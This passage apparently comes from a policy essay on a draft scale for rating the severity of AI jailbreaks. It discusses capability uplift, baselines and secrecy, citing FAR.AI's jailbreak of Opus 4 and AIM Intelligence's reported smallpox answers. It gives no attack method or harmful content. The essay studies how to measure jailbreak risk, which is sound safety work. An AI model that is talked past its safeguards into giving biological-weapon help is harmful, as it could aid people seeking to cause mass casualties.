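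Capability gain is the hardest to score, because FAR.AI did not compare the answers with what an attacker could find elsewhere. In Anthropic's planning trial, people using Opus 4 without safeguards scored 38 points higher than people using only the internet, so a jailbreak that kept most of the model's ability would presumably score above zero on this measure. But the draft scale reserves its top score for jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are mainly meant to stop novices, so a biological version of the scale would need to give more weight to how much a jailbreak helps novices.

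The baseline would also need attention, because the draft measures capability gain against the tools available on the day of the assessment. The same jailbreak is therefore rated less severe as other companies' models improve. In 2025 Anthropic had measured biological harm against the tools of 2023. With a fixed baseline like that, a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's model would give it too.

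Despite these problems, the new scale would have recorded FAR.AI's jailbreak, which added no days to the 2025 forecast because it was private. Secrecy lowers only one of the scale's four scores. The scale would also show what is missing from weaker claims. For example, AIM Intelligence published too little about its smallpox answers for anyone to score the capability gain.
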